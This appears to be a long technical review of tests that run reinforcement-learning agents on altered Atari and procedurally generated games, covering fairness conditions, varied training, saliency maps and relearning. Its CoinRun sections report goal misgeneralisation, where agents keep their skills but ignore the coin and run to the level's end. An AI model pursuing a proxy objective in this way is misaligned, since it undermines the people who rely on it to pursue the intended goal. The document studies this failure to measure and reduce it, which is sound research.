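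Finally, the altered game should make any change of goal visible to the agent. In the Breakout experiment with bricks that lose points, Kansky and colleagues used colours whose value the agent had been able to learn in training. HackAtari's version of River Raid does not make the change visible, because a fuel deposit that loses the agent 80 points looks exactly like one that earns 20. Each deposit the agent shoots lowers its score by 100 points compared with the original game. The deep Q-network scored 8,500 points less on this version. That would happen if it played exactly as before and shot about 85 deposits per episode, so its play may not have got worse.

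### Ten alterations compared

The table applies six of these conditions to ten alterations. It leaves out the condition about searching because that depends on how a study chose an alteration, not on the alteration itself. A question mark means the answer is a judgement not based on direct measurement.

| Alteration | Solvable | Information in training | Best policy carries over | Plausible | No harder for people | Goal unchanged or signalled |
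|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured objects | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shields moved by 1 or 3 pixels | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised paddle | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes? | yes |
| Lazy Pong opponent | yes | yes, but weak | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopped cars | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New maze | yes | partly | can be worked out | yes | no | yes |
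| Juggling three balls | yes | partly? | can be worked out | yes | no? | yes |
| Random transitions | depends on the noise | no | partly | no? | no | yes |
| Reversed controls | yes? | no | only by trial | yes | no? | yes |
| Reversed reward | yes | no | no | yes | no? | no |

Moving the shields in Space Invaders comes closest to meeting every condition. Delfosse and colleagues say that people often don't notice the change. With the shields one pixel to the right, the deep Q-network's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, but PPO's rose from 1,406 to 1,533 and i-DQN's from 3,225 to 3,853. With a three-pixel shift, all three scored lower than on the original, and i-DQN dropped to 1,037. Scores vary a lot between episodes, so the small gains may be due to chance. But PPO and i-DQN, which coped with the one-pixel shift, had learned from the same fixed game as the deep Q-network, so it is hard to attribute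 that agent's fall to the game.

HackAtari creates the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man by setting the game's level number, which suggests that a player who cleared enough levels would reach this maze in the original game. If so, the maze is an off-policy state for an agent that never gets that far, rather than a real alteration of the game. That would make the test fairer than most, although it is the one on which people did noticeably worse.

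Stopping the cars in Freeway produces the opposite disagreement. People find this version much easier, but partly because they know real traffic, which the agent does not. A critic who cares about how simple the altered game is will accept the test, while a defender who cares about what information the agent had will object. IMPALA's score of 35 counts against the defender, since that agent had also trained only on moving traffic. But an agent could get this score by heading upwards and mostly ignoring the cars, so the result doesn't prove that agents can learn the right way to treat stopped cars from the original game.

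The designers' modes in Rusu and colleagues' study meet the condition about searching better than any other collection, but by design they violate the condition about human difficulty. The simplifications in the human study meet the condition about human difficulty but violate the one about searching, because Delfosse and colleagues chose ones on which most agents already did worse. Using both collections would help, because each controls for a weakness of the other.

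LazyEnemy is harder to classify as fair or unfair. Researchers already knew that some Pong agents copied the opponent when they built this version, in which copying fails, so in a sense they had searched for a change that would break the agent. But the two policies should produce opposite results in this version, and a tester who wants to know which one an agent has learned has to choose a case where they differ. The choice is unfair only if the tester then treats the result as a typical score on altered games.

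The conditions therefore don't all matter equally. An unsolvable game or a secret change of goal spoils a test for nearly any purpose. If training left out information the agent needed, that matters when a critic blames the agent for failing, but much less when someone only wants to know whether the agent would work in the new version. For example, someone who plans to use an agent with reversed controls needs to know that it will fail, even if the test is unfair to the agent.

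## How far varied training removes the objection

The defenders object to training on one fixed game, so an obvious remedy is to train on several versions. If one version leaves open which features matter, more versions should narrow them down. But training discourages the agent from following a cue only when doing so lowers its reward, which happens only where the cue and the true cause call for different actions.

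In the toy version of Pong, nine policies fit the training game because the ball and the opponent are always on the same side of the agent's paddle. If a second context has an opponent that sometimes stays below the paddle while the ball is above it, training determines the best action for that combination, and three policies remain. If the opposite combination also occurs, only the policy that follows the ball remains. Adding a thousand contexts that changed only the ball's speed to the original game would rule out none of the nine policies.

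Let p be the share of training contexts in which the cue and the true cause disagree, and L the return that an agent loses in such a context by following the cue. The average cost of following the cue is p × L. If a designer draws n contexts at random, the chance that the cue never fails in any of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, this chance is 37% for 100 contexts and 0.7% for 500. If the designer keeps the relevant factor constant, p is zero and no number of contexts will help.

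### More levels in CoinRun and Procgen

OpenAI built the platform game CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs. A program generates the levels, which differ in layout, obstacles and enemies. The player starts at the far left, and the only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of different sizes, using either the small network of the original deep Q-network or a larger one. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

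| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels, with either the small or the larger network, solved almost every training level but only two thirds of new ones. The number of levels needed to close this gap depends on the network as well as the game. With 4,000 training levels, the larger network had nearly closed it, while the small one still scored 12 points lower on new levels than on training levels. In a maze game, agents with the larger network and a memory solved 99% of their 16,000 training mazes but only 87%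 of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen's 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also imitated Atari training by presenting the same levels in the same order in every episode. Agents had to complete each level to reach the next, and they rarely got past the twentieth. Most became competent on the first several levels, but when the researchers randomized the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

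Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that training on a small set of levels encourages memorising. An agent may recognise a level because, for example, it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. It can then use what it remembers about the rest of the level, much as people do when they try to finish a familiar game in record time. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy without this level-specific knowledge may earn less reward on the training levels than one with it, even if it does better on new levels.

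The number of levels matters because memorising works less well as the set grows. But adding levels does not make an agent less likely to use a cue that works in all of them. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ignored it and ran right would score as well as one that looked for it. Even a score of 98.3% on new levels is therefore not evidence of which strategy an agent learned.

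### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) separated these two policies in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a PPO agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Koch and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

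An agent that runs right will still hit some coins by accident. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to estimate the rate of accidental hits, got it in 55.50%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as when it was visible. That agent had trained on levels from a pool of nearly 100 million, all with the coin at the end.

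A little variation in the right factor was enough to change this. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. They then measured the share of test levels in which the agent ran past the coin to the end. Moving the coin just 2% of the time in training cut that share to roughly a third, and moving it more often reduced the share further.

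Ignoring the coin reduced the average reward in this training only slightly. In the 2023 repetition, an agent running right missed about 40% of moved coins. At that rate, if 2% of coins have moved, it would lose the reward in only 0.8% of training levels. But it would lose the whole reward in those levels, which probably makes the mistake easier to learn from than the tiny disadvantages a Pong agent might suffer in every rally by copying its opponent.

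Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, at intervals of a tenth of the level's length, which allows three positions. Agents trained this way then collected coins anywhere in the level. Training therefore did not have to include the tested positions, as long as the coin was sometimes away from the end of the level.

Moving the coin resolves one ambiguity but leaves others. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so it couldn't rely on a fixed location. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always chose the star, because nothing in training had separated the gem's colour from its shape. To prevent this, the designer would have had to decide that shape was what mattered and then vary the colour too.

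### When the informative levels are rare

Training an agent to maximize average return gives little weight to rare contexts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly drawn levels still learned the wrong objective when too few of the levels distinguished it from the right one.

The alternative tested there chooses levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. If the agent loses the full reward by running past the coin, its regret on that level is high however rare such levels are, so a training method that searches for high regret will present them more often. This method prevented goal misgeneralisation in many of the cases where random selection had failed. But it needs a level generator that can place the coin elsewhere, so it would not help an agent restricted to one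 fixed game.

### Matching the test to the training

What a tester can fairly expect depends on how the training and test contexts relate. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for games whose levels come from a random generator:

| Training contexts | Test contexts | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Full range | Little from standard methods if the new levels are very different |
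| A small random set | Full range | Good scores if the agent learned what the levels have in common instead of memorising them |
| Full range | New levels from the same range | Good scores, since the test checks little beyond memorising |

The first arrangement, training on a single context, is so demanding that Kirk and colleagues found no examples of it among benchmarks that rely entirely on random generation. Where designers can control each factor, tests of this kind usually change only the images. Altered-Atari tests also usually start from a single context, but they often change the rules as well.

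Tests can be more precise when each factor in a game can be controlled separately. Suppose an agent trains on two sets of Pong games. In the first, the ball moves at anywhere from half to full speed and the paddle is always full-sized. In the second, the paddle is anywhere from half to full size and the ball always moves at full speed. Testing the agent with a three-quarter-speed ball and a full-sized paddle is interpolation, since training covered that range. Testing it with a half-speed ball and a half-sized paddle combines familiar values in a new way. Testing it with a double-speed ball is extrapolation, because no ball in training moved that fast.

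Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest and extrapolation hardest, especially for factors with no natural order, such as a choice of colour schemes. They see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with entirely unfamiliar values, which would require prior knowledge, strong inductive biases or a way to adapt during the test. They also expect extrapolation to be easier when the factor varied at least somewhat in training, and the CoinRun result with three coin positions fits this well.

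By these standards, most tests on altered Atari games require extrapolation from a single value. The opponent in ordinary Pong always follows the ball in the same way, so an agent cannot learn from training that opponents differ. This supports the defenders' claim that the test is hard, but an agent can still succeed, as the Pong agent with object masks did.

### Wider exploration of the same contexts

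An agent can also get more varied experience from the contexts it already has. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-networks to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms. The 40 training tasks differed in the starting position, the goal and the doorways. The agents took many random actions at first and gradually fewer, over 50,000 to 500,000 steps. They stored all their experience, so the early exploration stayed in the training data.

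The researchers then used two sets of 40 new tasks. One set kept the rooms and goals from training but changed the starting position and direction, so the agent could have reached these starting states during training. The other set also changed the doorways, so the agent could not have reached its starting states during training. Agents that had explored for longer did better on both sets, although their training scores were similar.

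Varied training helps in the reachable states because anything that can follow from a reachable state is also reachable, so a policy that is optimal in all of them will be optimal throughout the test. Ordinary training doesn't require such a policy, because an agent can play well without learning about states that a good player no longer visits. Weltevrede and colleagues have no similar proof for the new doorways, but they think the more varied experience gave the networks a more useful internal representation of the rooms.

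The argument about reachable states also applies to a single game, and it fits the earlier finding that random opening moves greatly improved an Amidar agent's performance on altered versions. OpenAI similarly found that, with 500 training levels in CoinRun, random actions or a bonus for less predictable play improved scores on new levels more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting did.

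Exploration therefore weakens the defenders' objection when the agent could have found the missing information in the training game. It doesn't help the agent distinguish cues that always occur together there, such as the coin and the end of the level in ordinary CoinRun.

### Whether varied training changes the question

Critics can object that varied training solves the problem by giving up the original test. If an agent practises against lazy Pong opponents and is then tested against lazy opponents, the test is in-distribution, meaning that training could have produced the same situations. A good score shows that the agent learned what it practised, but critics wanted to know whether what it learned from the ordinary game would still work when the game changed.

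This objection is sound for the factors that varied in training. Success against lazy opponents after such practice is no evidence that ordinary Pong was enough to learn from. That success also depends on somebody having known that the opponent's behaviour was worth varying. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless want training on the full range, with new levels for the test, to become the standard in reinforcement learning, because it resembles the real use of agents more closely than scoring an agent on its training game does.

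A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by varying some factors in training and changing others only in the test. For example, an agent could train on Pong with many ball speeds, paddle sizes and colours, but face the lazy opponent only in the test. Defenders could then no longer argue that the agent had no reason to expect any change. They could still argue that its training never separated the ball's movement from the opponent's, so a failure would not settle the dispute, though it would be hard to dismiss a success as the result of practice.

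Another design, based on the coin experiments, could include a lazy opponent in a small share of the training games and then test the agent against an opponent that moves in parallel with the agent's own paddle. If the agent had only learned to handle lazy opponents, it would probably fail. If the few games where the cues disagreed had taught it to follow the ball, it should succeed, as the CoinRun agents did with coins in new places.

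Such experiments have become quick to run. Delfosse and colleagues point out that JAXtari, their 2026 rewrite of the Atari games, lets researchers randomise a game's rules and images throughout training without slowing the simulation. In their robustness tests, however, they trained agents only on the unmodified games, so their results measure how badly such agents fail on altered versions but not how much varied training would reduce that failure.

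Even a designer with unlimited computing power has to decide what to vary. Shah and colleagues see anticipating every relevant kind of variety as a core difficulty, because many features of any training environment stay fixed without anyone noticing. Koch and colleagues give an example from a maze game where each chest needs a key and only opening chests earns a reward. Every training maze was different, but all had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

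## What a failed test shows about the agent

Failure on an altered game can count against a claim about an agent even if the agent never saw the change in training. People make at least four claims about game-playing agents: that an agent plays its game well, that it has learned the game's objects and rules, that its learning algorithm produces general skills, and that it is safe to use where conditions change. The same failure affects each of these claims differently.

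### Playing the original game well

A deep Q-network that averages 19 points in ordinary Pong plays ordinary Pong well, even if it loses to a lazy opponent. If that is all anyone claims about the agent, the fact that it never saw such an opponent in training fully excuses the loss. *Toybox* accepts that overfitting a policy to its training game is reasonable if nobody will use the agent anywhere else.

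A game includes situations that a particular agent seldom reaches. Anyone who clears the wall in Breakout must first face a single remaining brick, and which brick is left depends on how they have played. An agent that struggles to hit a last brick in one corner has a weakness in the original game, even if that weakness doesn't show in its average score.

### Checking whether an agent has learned Breakout

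People who speak only English don't know Mandarin, even though they are not to blame for failing to understand it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives this as an example of a failure that really does come from missing knowledge. Similarly, when an agent that is said to have learned a game's objects and rules fails on an altered version, the fact that it never saw the alteration in training may explain why it lacks that knowledge, but doesn't show that it has it. Unfamiliarity is a good defense only when the alteration changes the rule the agent is said to have learned. For example, an agent that fails with reversed controls may have learned the original controls perfectly.

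"Has learned Breakout" is too vague to test, so the *Toybox* researchers replaced it with three requirements:

- The agent quickly hits any brick that is the only one left.
- It returns the ball whatever the angle of the launch.
- It quickly finishes a nearly complete tunnel anywhere in the wall, because a ball trapped above the bricks removes many of them in a short time.

Two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million, averaged 407 and 777 points out of a possible 864. Each agent then had 30 trials for every brick and every launch angle, with a single life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

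Both agents did well with unfamiliar launch angles. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole level at least once from every angle except horizontal, which makes scoring impossible. After vertical launches, it sometimes hit the ball straight up and down the middle without making progress. The results for single bricks were mixed. The agents typically needed about 20 steps to hit some bricks and about 400 to hit others, with no obvious pattern.

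The agents clearly failed the tunnel requirement. They sent the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged. One favoured the right side of the wall and the other the centre column, so each was good at making only one particular tunnel. This supports Marcus's doubt that such agents have a general concept of a tunnel, although two agents are a small sample. Their successes with unfamiliar angles count against the broader claim that they learn nothing they can use in new situations.

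A later set of *Toybox* experiments shows that a passed test can be misleading too. In Amidar, the enemies follow a fixed route. The researchers made them move in other ways, such as chasing the player, and started them close by. The agent survived surprisingly well, but only because it used its limited supply of jumps to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed the route it had trained on. The researchers concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

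### Four causes of a lower score

An agent may score lower on an altered game for several reasons, and only some of them count against the claim that it has learned the objects and rules. It may rely on a shortcut, or the picture may be so unfamiliar that its network responds unpredictably. The alteration may also change the best policy, or require the player to notice the change and adjust during play, which a frozen agent with little memory can't do.

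| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a shortcut | Make the cue misleading but leave everything else familiar | The score falls, while an agent that never had the cue keeps its score |
| Unfamiliar picture | Change the look of something that doesn't affect play | The score falls here too |
| Changed best policy | Retrain an agent on the altered version, then test it on the original | It does well on the altered version and badly on the original |
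| Failure to adapt | Let some players learn during the test | They recover, while frozen agents don't |

None of these controls is decisive alone. For instance, a retrained agent may do badly on the original game because it has learned a new shortcut on the altered one.

In Pong, several controls suggest that agents failed because they had learned a shortcut. Most agents trained on ordinary Pong failed on LazyEnemy, even though it looks familiar and agents can learn to play it well. Added difficulty is an unlikely explanation, since the change probably makes the opponent weaker by giving it further to travel for the next shot. The readable agent's decision tree also showed the shortcut directly.

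The evidence is weaker for most other games. Because Delfosse and colleagues simplified the games, added difficulty cannot explain a lower score, but the other causes still could. Seaquest without enemies is easier for people, but it also shows the agent screens unlike those in training. The deep Q-network's sharp drop in score on that version could therefore come from reliance on a shortcut, the unfamiliar screens or both.

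As a control, Beylier and colleagues also recoloured the wall and score display in Breakout. The agents that failed when the bricks changed colour coped with that change, so they were not reacting to just any new colour.

Altering only one thing at a time is hard. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change other things that matter. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. JAXtari should make better controls practical, because researchers can add changes separately or together and retrain quickly. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents given lists of objects complete 100 million steps in under 17 minutes.

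### Why heat maps don't identify the cue

Inspecting the network seems a more direct way to find out what an agent uses. One common tool is a heat map, also called a saliency or attention map. To make one, researchers may blur or cover each small part of the screen in turn and measure how much the network's output changes. The areas with the largest effect appear brightest.

Delfosse and colleagues made maps for two kinds of Pong agent, PPO agents and deep Q-networks. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from agents that play for the right reasons. But both kinds of agent failed when the opponent became invisible.

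A simplified policy shows how this can happen. Let b, o and p be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's paddle. Suppose the agent moves up when

w₁(b − p) + w₂(o − p) > 0

and down when the sum is negative. In ordinary Pong, b and o are nearly equal, so the agent moves in much the same way whether it gives more weight to the ball or to the opponent. With w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.9, all three objects affect its choice, so all three can appear on a heat map.

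Now suppose the ball arrives 40 pixels above the agent's paddle while a lazy opponent is 20 pixels below it. The sum is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 20 = −14, so the agent moves down and misses. With the weights reversed, the sum is 34 and the agent moves up. A map of either agent can highlight the ball and both paddles, because it shows where a change in the picture affects the agent, not how the agent uses the information. In a formula this simple, the relative brightness of the objects might reveal the weights, but a real network's response to an object varies from screen to screen.

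Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers use these maps. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but researchers had checked only three of the 46 (7%) by experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. In Breakout, the map was bright around a tunnel, suggesting that the agent was aiming at it. If it was, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted or mirrored the bricks. The bright area didn't keep the same pattern, so the brightness depended partly on where the tunnel was.

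In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to track its progress along a memorised route. To test this, the researchers changed only the displayed score by freezing it, making it count down, randomising it or resetting it from time to time. The agent collected less reward in every case, usually because it died early, but the maps stayed almost the same. They had correctly suggested that the score mattered, but they did not show when the agent would play badly.

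The last explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. It was based on the impression that enemies close to the player seemed brighter, but the researchers found no meaningful link between brightness and distance, even when they moved the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using heat maps to suggest explanations and experiments to test them. They advise stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow. Some published claims can't be tested. For example, it's unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

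Decision trees are more informative because they contain the actual tests that lead to an action. But the readable agents' trees are easy to follow only because people defined the objects and relations in them beforehand. The trees were also converted from a small neural network that had first been trained to choose the actions. An ordinary network that works from the screen has no such list of tests.

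### Whether an agent can know more than it shows

Defenders can also argue that an agent has the right knowledge but something about the test prevents the agent from using it. Psychologists and linguists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in the 1960s. For example, people who know the grammar of a language sometimes still get lost in a long sentence because their memory is limited.

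Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should take this distinction seriously. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. In experiments that require no hand movements, they look longer at objects that seem to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, since chimpanzees might be unable to speak only because they lack the right vocal tract. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar.

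Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. One of Firestone's examples resembles the defence of Atari agents. Many image-recognition networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture did not reliably indicate the object, the networks learned to use shape. They had always been able to learn this, but their earlier training had not required it.

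This example only partly supports the defenders. It shows that a network of that design can learn to use shape, but not that the original network already used it. Similarly, a Pong agent that could learn to follow the ball may not have done so.

If a defender blames every failure on the test, no result could count against the claim that the agent has knowledge the test didn't reveal. We then can't use that claim to predict what the agent will do or explain what it has done. To make the claim useful, the defender has to name what kept the agent from using its knowledge and describe a test without that obstacle.

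Firestone's own approach meets this standard. Some image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and poor eyesight could not explain the difference. Firestone concludes that the networks probably lacked the ability, but allows that another test might reveal it.

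Unfamiliar images can't explain the Pong agent's failures on LazyEnemy, but someone defending the agent could still suggest that the early layers of its network locate the ball accurately and the later layers ignore it. Researchers could test this by keeping the early layers, retraining the rest and checking whether the agent learns to follow the ball unusually quickly.

### Relearning and general skills

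Anyone who claims that an algorithm produces general skills has to specify what the agent trains on. If the claim is about training on many varied games, an agent trained on only one can fairly be excused for failing a version it never saw. That excuse doesn't work if the algorithm is supposed to extract general skills from a single game, because the agent should then be able to cope without having seen the altered version. Some agents trained only on ordinary Pong have coped with the LazyEnemy version, so the standard is not impossible to meet in that case.

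In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested the deep Q-network using the built-in modes and difficulties of four Atari 2600 games. They trained agents on each game's default version for 50 million frames and tested them on nine other versions. One of the games was HERO, in which the player searches a cave system for a trapped miner.

They also trained agents with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They used two common forms together. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and ℓ2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights:

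(λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

with λ = 0.0001. These are the average scores over five runs on seven of the nine versions:

| Altered version | Ordinary agent | Regularised agent | Best single action | Trained directly on this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 76 | 1,425 |
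| HERO, starting at level 10 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 326 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 2 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 193 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, invisible invaders | 179 | 290 | 175 | 518 |

The "best single action" column gives the score for repeating the one action that works best. The ordinary agent scored barely more than this against invisible invaders, and less than this in Freeway's heavier traffic. Regularisation raised the average score on seven of the nine versions. But in the heavier traffic, the regularised agent scored only slightly more than a chicken that never stops walking, so it may have learned little about avoiding cars.

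Regularisation also lowered scores on the original games, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout. In Breakout, the regularised agent scored lower on both the original and the version with hidden bricks, but the gap between the two scores shrank from 29 points to 3, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who compared only the gaps.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agents at intervals during training. On the version of Freeway with heavier traffic, scores rose and then fell as the agents continued to practise the original game. The agents had apparently learned something useful for both versions and later lost it by specialising.

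The researchers then let the agents continue training on the altered versions for another 50 million frames, which is known as fine-tuning. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch:

| Altered version | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million frames | Fine-tuned ordinary agent | Fine-tuned regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
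| Freeway, cars that change speed | 29.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 | 1,425 | 5,027 | 497 | 4,105 |
| HERO, starting at level 10 | 326 | 324 | 93 | 211 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 68 | 55 | 69 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 754 | 980 | 926 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, invisible invaders | 518 | 568 | 574 | 583 |

The fine-tuned regularised agents beat those trained from scratch for 50 million frames on eight of the nine versions. Fine-tuned agents had also trained for 50 million frames on the original game, so agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames are a fairer comparison. The fine-tuned regularised agents still did better than these on six of the nine, though sometimes only slightly. Both kinds of fine-tuned agent did worse than agents trained from scratch on HERO from level 10, so earlier training can also hinder later learning.

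Testing how fast an agent relearns is in one respect fairer than using its zero-shot score, because the agent gets the experience that its defenders say it lacked. If earlier training taught the agent anything useful about the game, it should learn an altered version faster than a new agent does. After 10 million frames of Space Invaders with moving shields, the fine-tuned regularised agent scored 702, compared with 204 for an agent trained from scratch.

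But fast relearning doesn't show what the agent knew. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning helped in the version of Freeway with heavier traffic mainly because the agent already tended to move up. Rewards are so rare in that version that a new agent seldom finds one, while an agent that keeps moving up soon does.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They kept only the regularised network's early layers, which process the picture, and restarted the later ones, which turn that information into actions. In Space Invaders with moving shields, this agent scored 998 points, close to the fully reused network's 1,034. In Freeway with heavier traffic, it scored only 0.7, compared with 25.4 for the fully reused network. Transfer in Space Invaders therefore came mostly from the early layers, while in Freeway it depended on the later ones.

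Relearning can also destroy skills that a zero-shot test would detect. The ordinary agent scored 43 in Breakout with hidden bricks before practicing on that version, but only 11.5 after 10 million frames of fine-tuning. Fifty million frames is also too long to count as a quick adjustment, since it amounts to more than nine days of continuous play.

The measure is thus better suited to judging algorithms than to finding out whether a finished agent relies on a shortcut. It can also show the benefit of broader experience. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) took a network trained on the default versions of 40 Atari games and fine-tuned it on new versions. It reports that this worked significantly better than training from scratch, and also beat a deep Q-network trained on a single game with 16 times as much data.

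### Safety where conditions change

A claim that an agent is safe to use in changing conditions includes conditions it never saw in training, so their unfamiliarity doesn't excuse a failure. If the controls might be reversed where the agent will work, its failure with reversed controls matters, even if its training could not have prepared it. Failures under changes that can't happen there are irrelevant to the claim, however bad they are.

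The *Toybox* researchers compare such checks to acceptance testing, in which a buyer tries out a product before agreeing to use it. A single serious failure under realistic conditions can be enough to reject an agent, but a series of successes proves much less. Suppose an agent passes 30 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 9.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

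Thirty successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten, even under the conditions tested. Published tests also become less informative if developers start training for them. Delfosse and colleagues see this as a risk for HackAtari as it becomes more popular.

An agent may fail without warning. An operator who relied on the predictions of Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent would have thought it was doing well while it mostly stood still.

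The cause of a failure makes little difference to whether the agent is safe to use as it is, but it affects how to repair it. The readable Pong agent had been using the wrong cue, and removing the opponent from its input fixed the problem. In Kangaroo the problem was the reward, so Delfosse and colleagues gave their readable agents an additional reward based on the distance to the joey, and they then completed the level.
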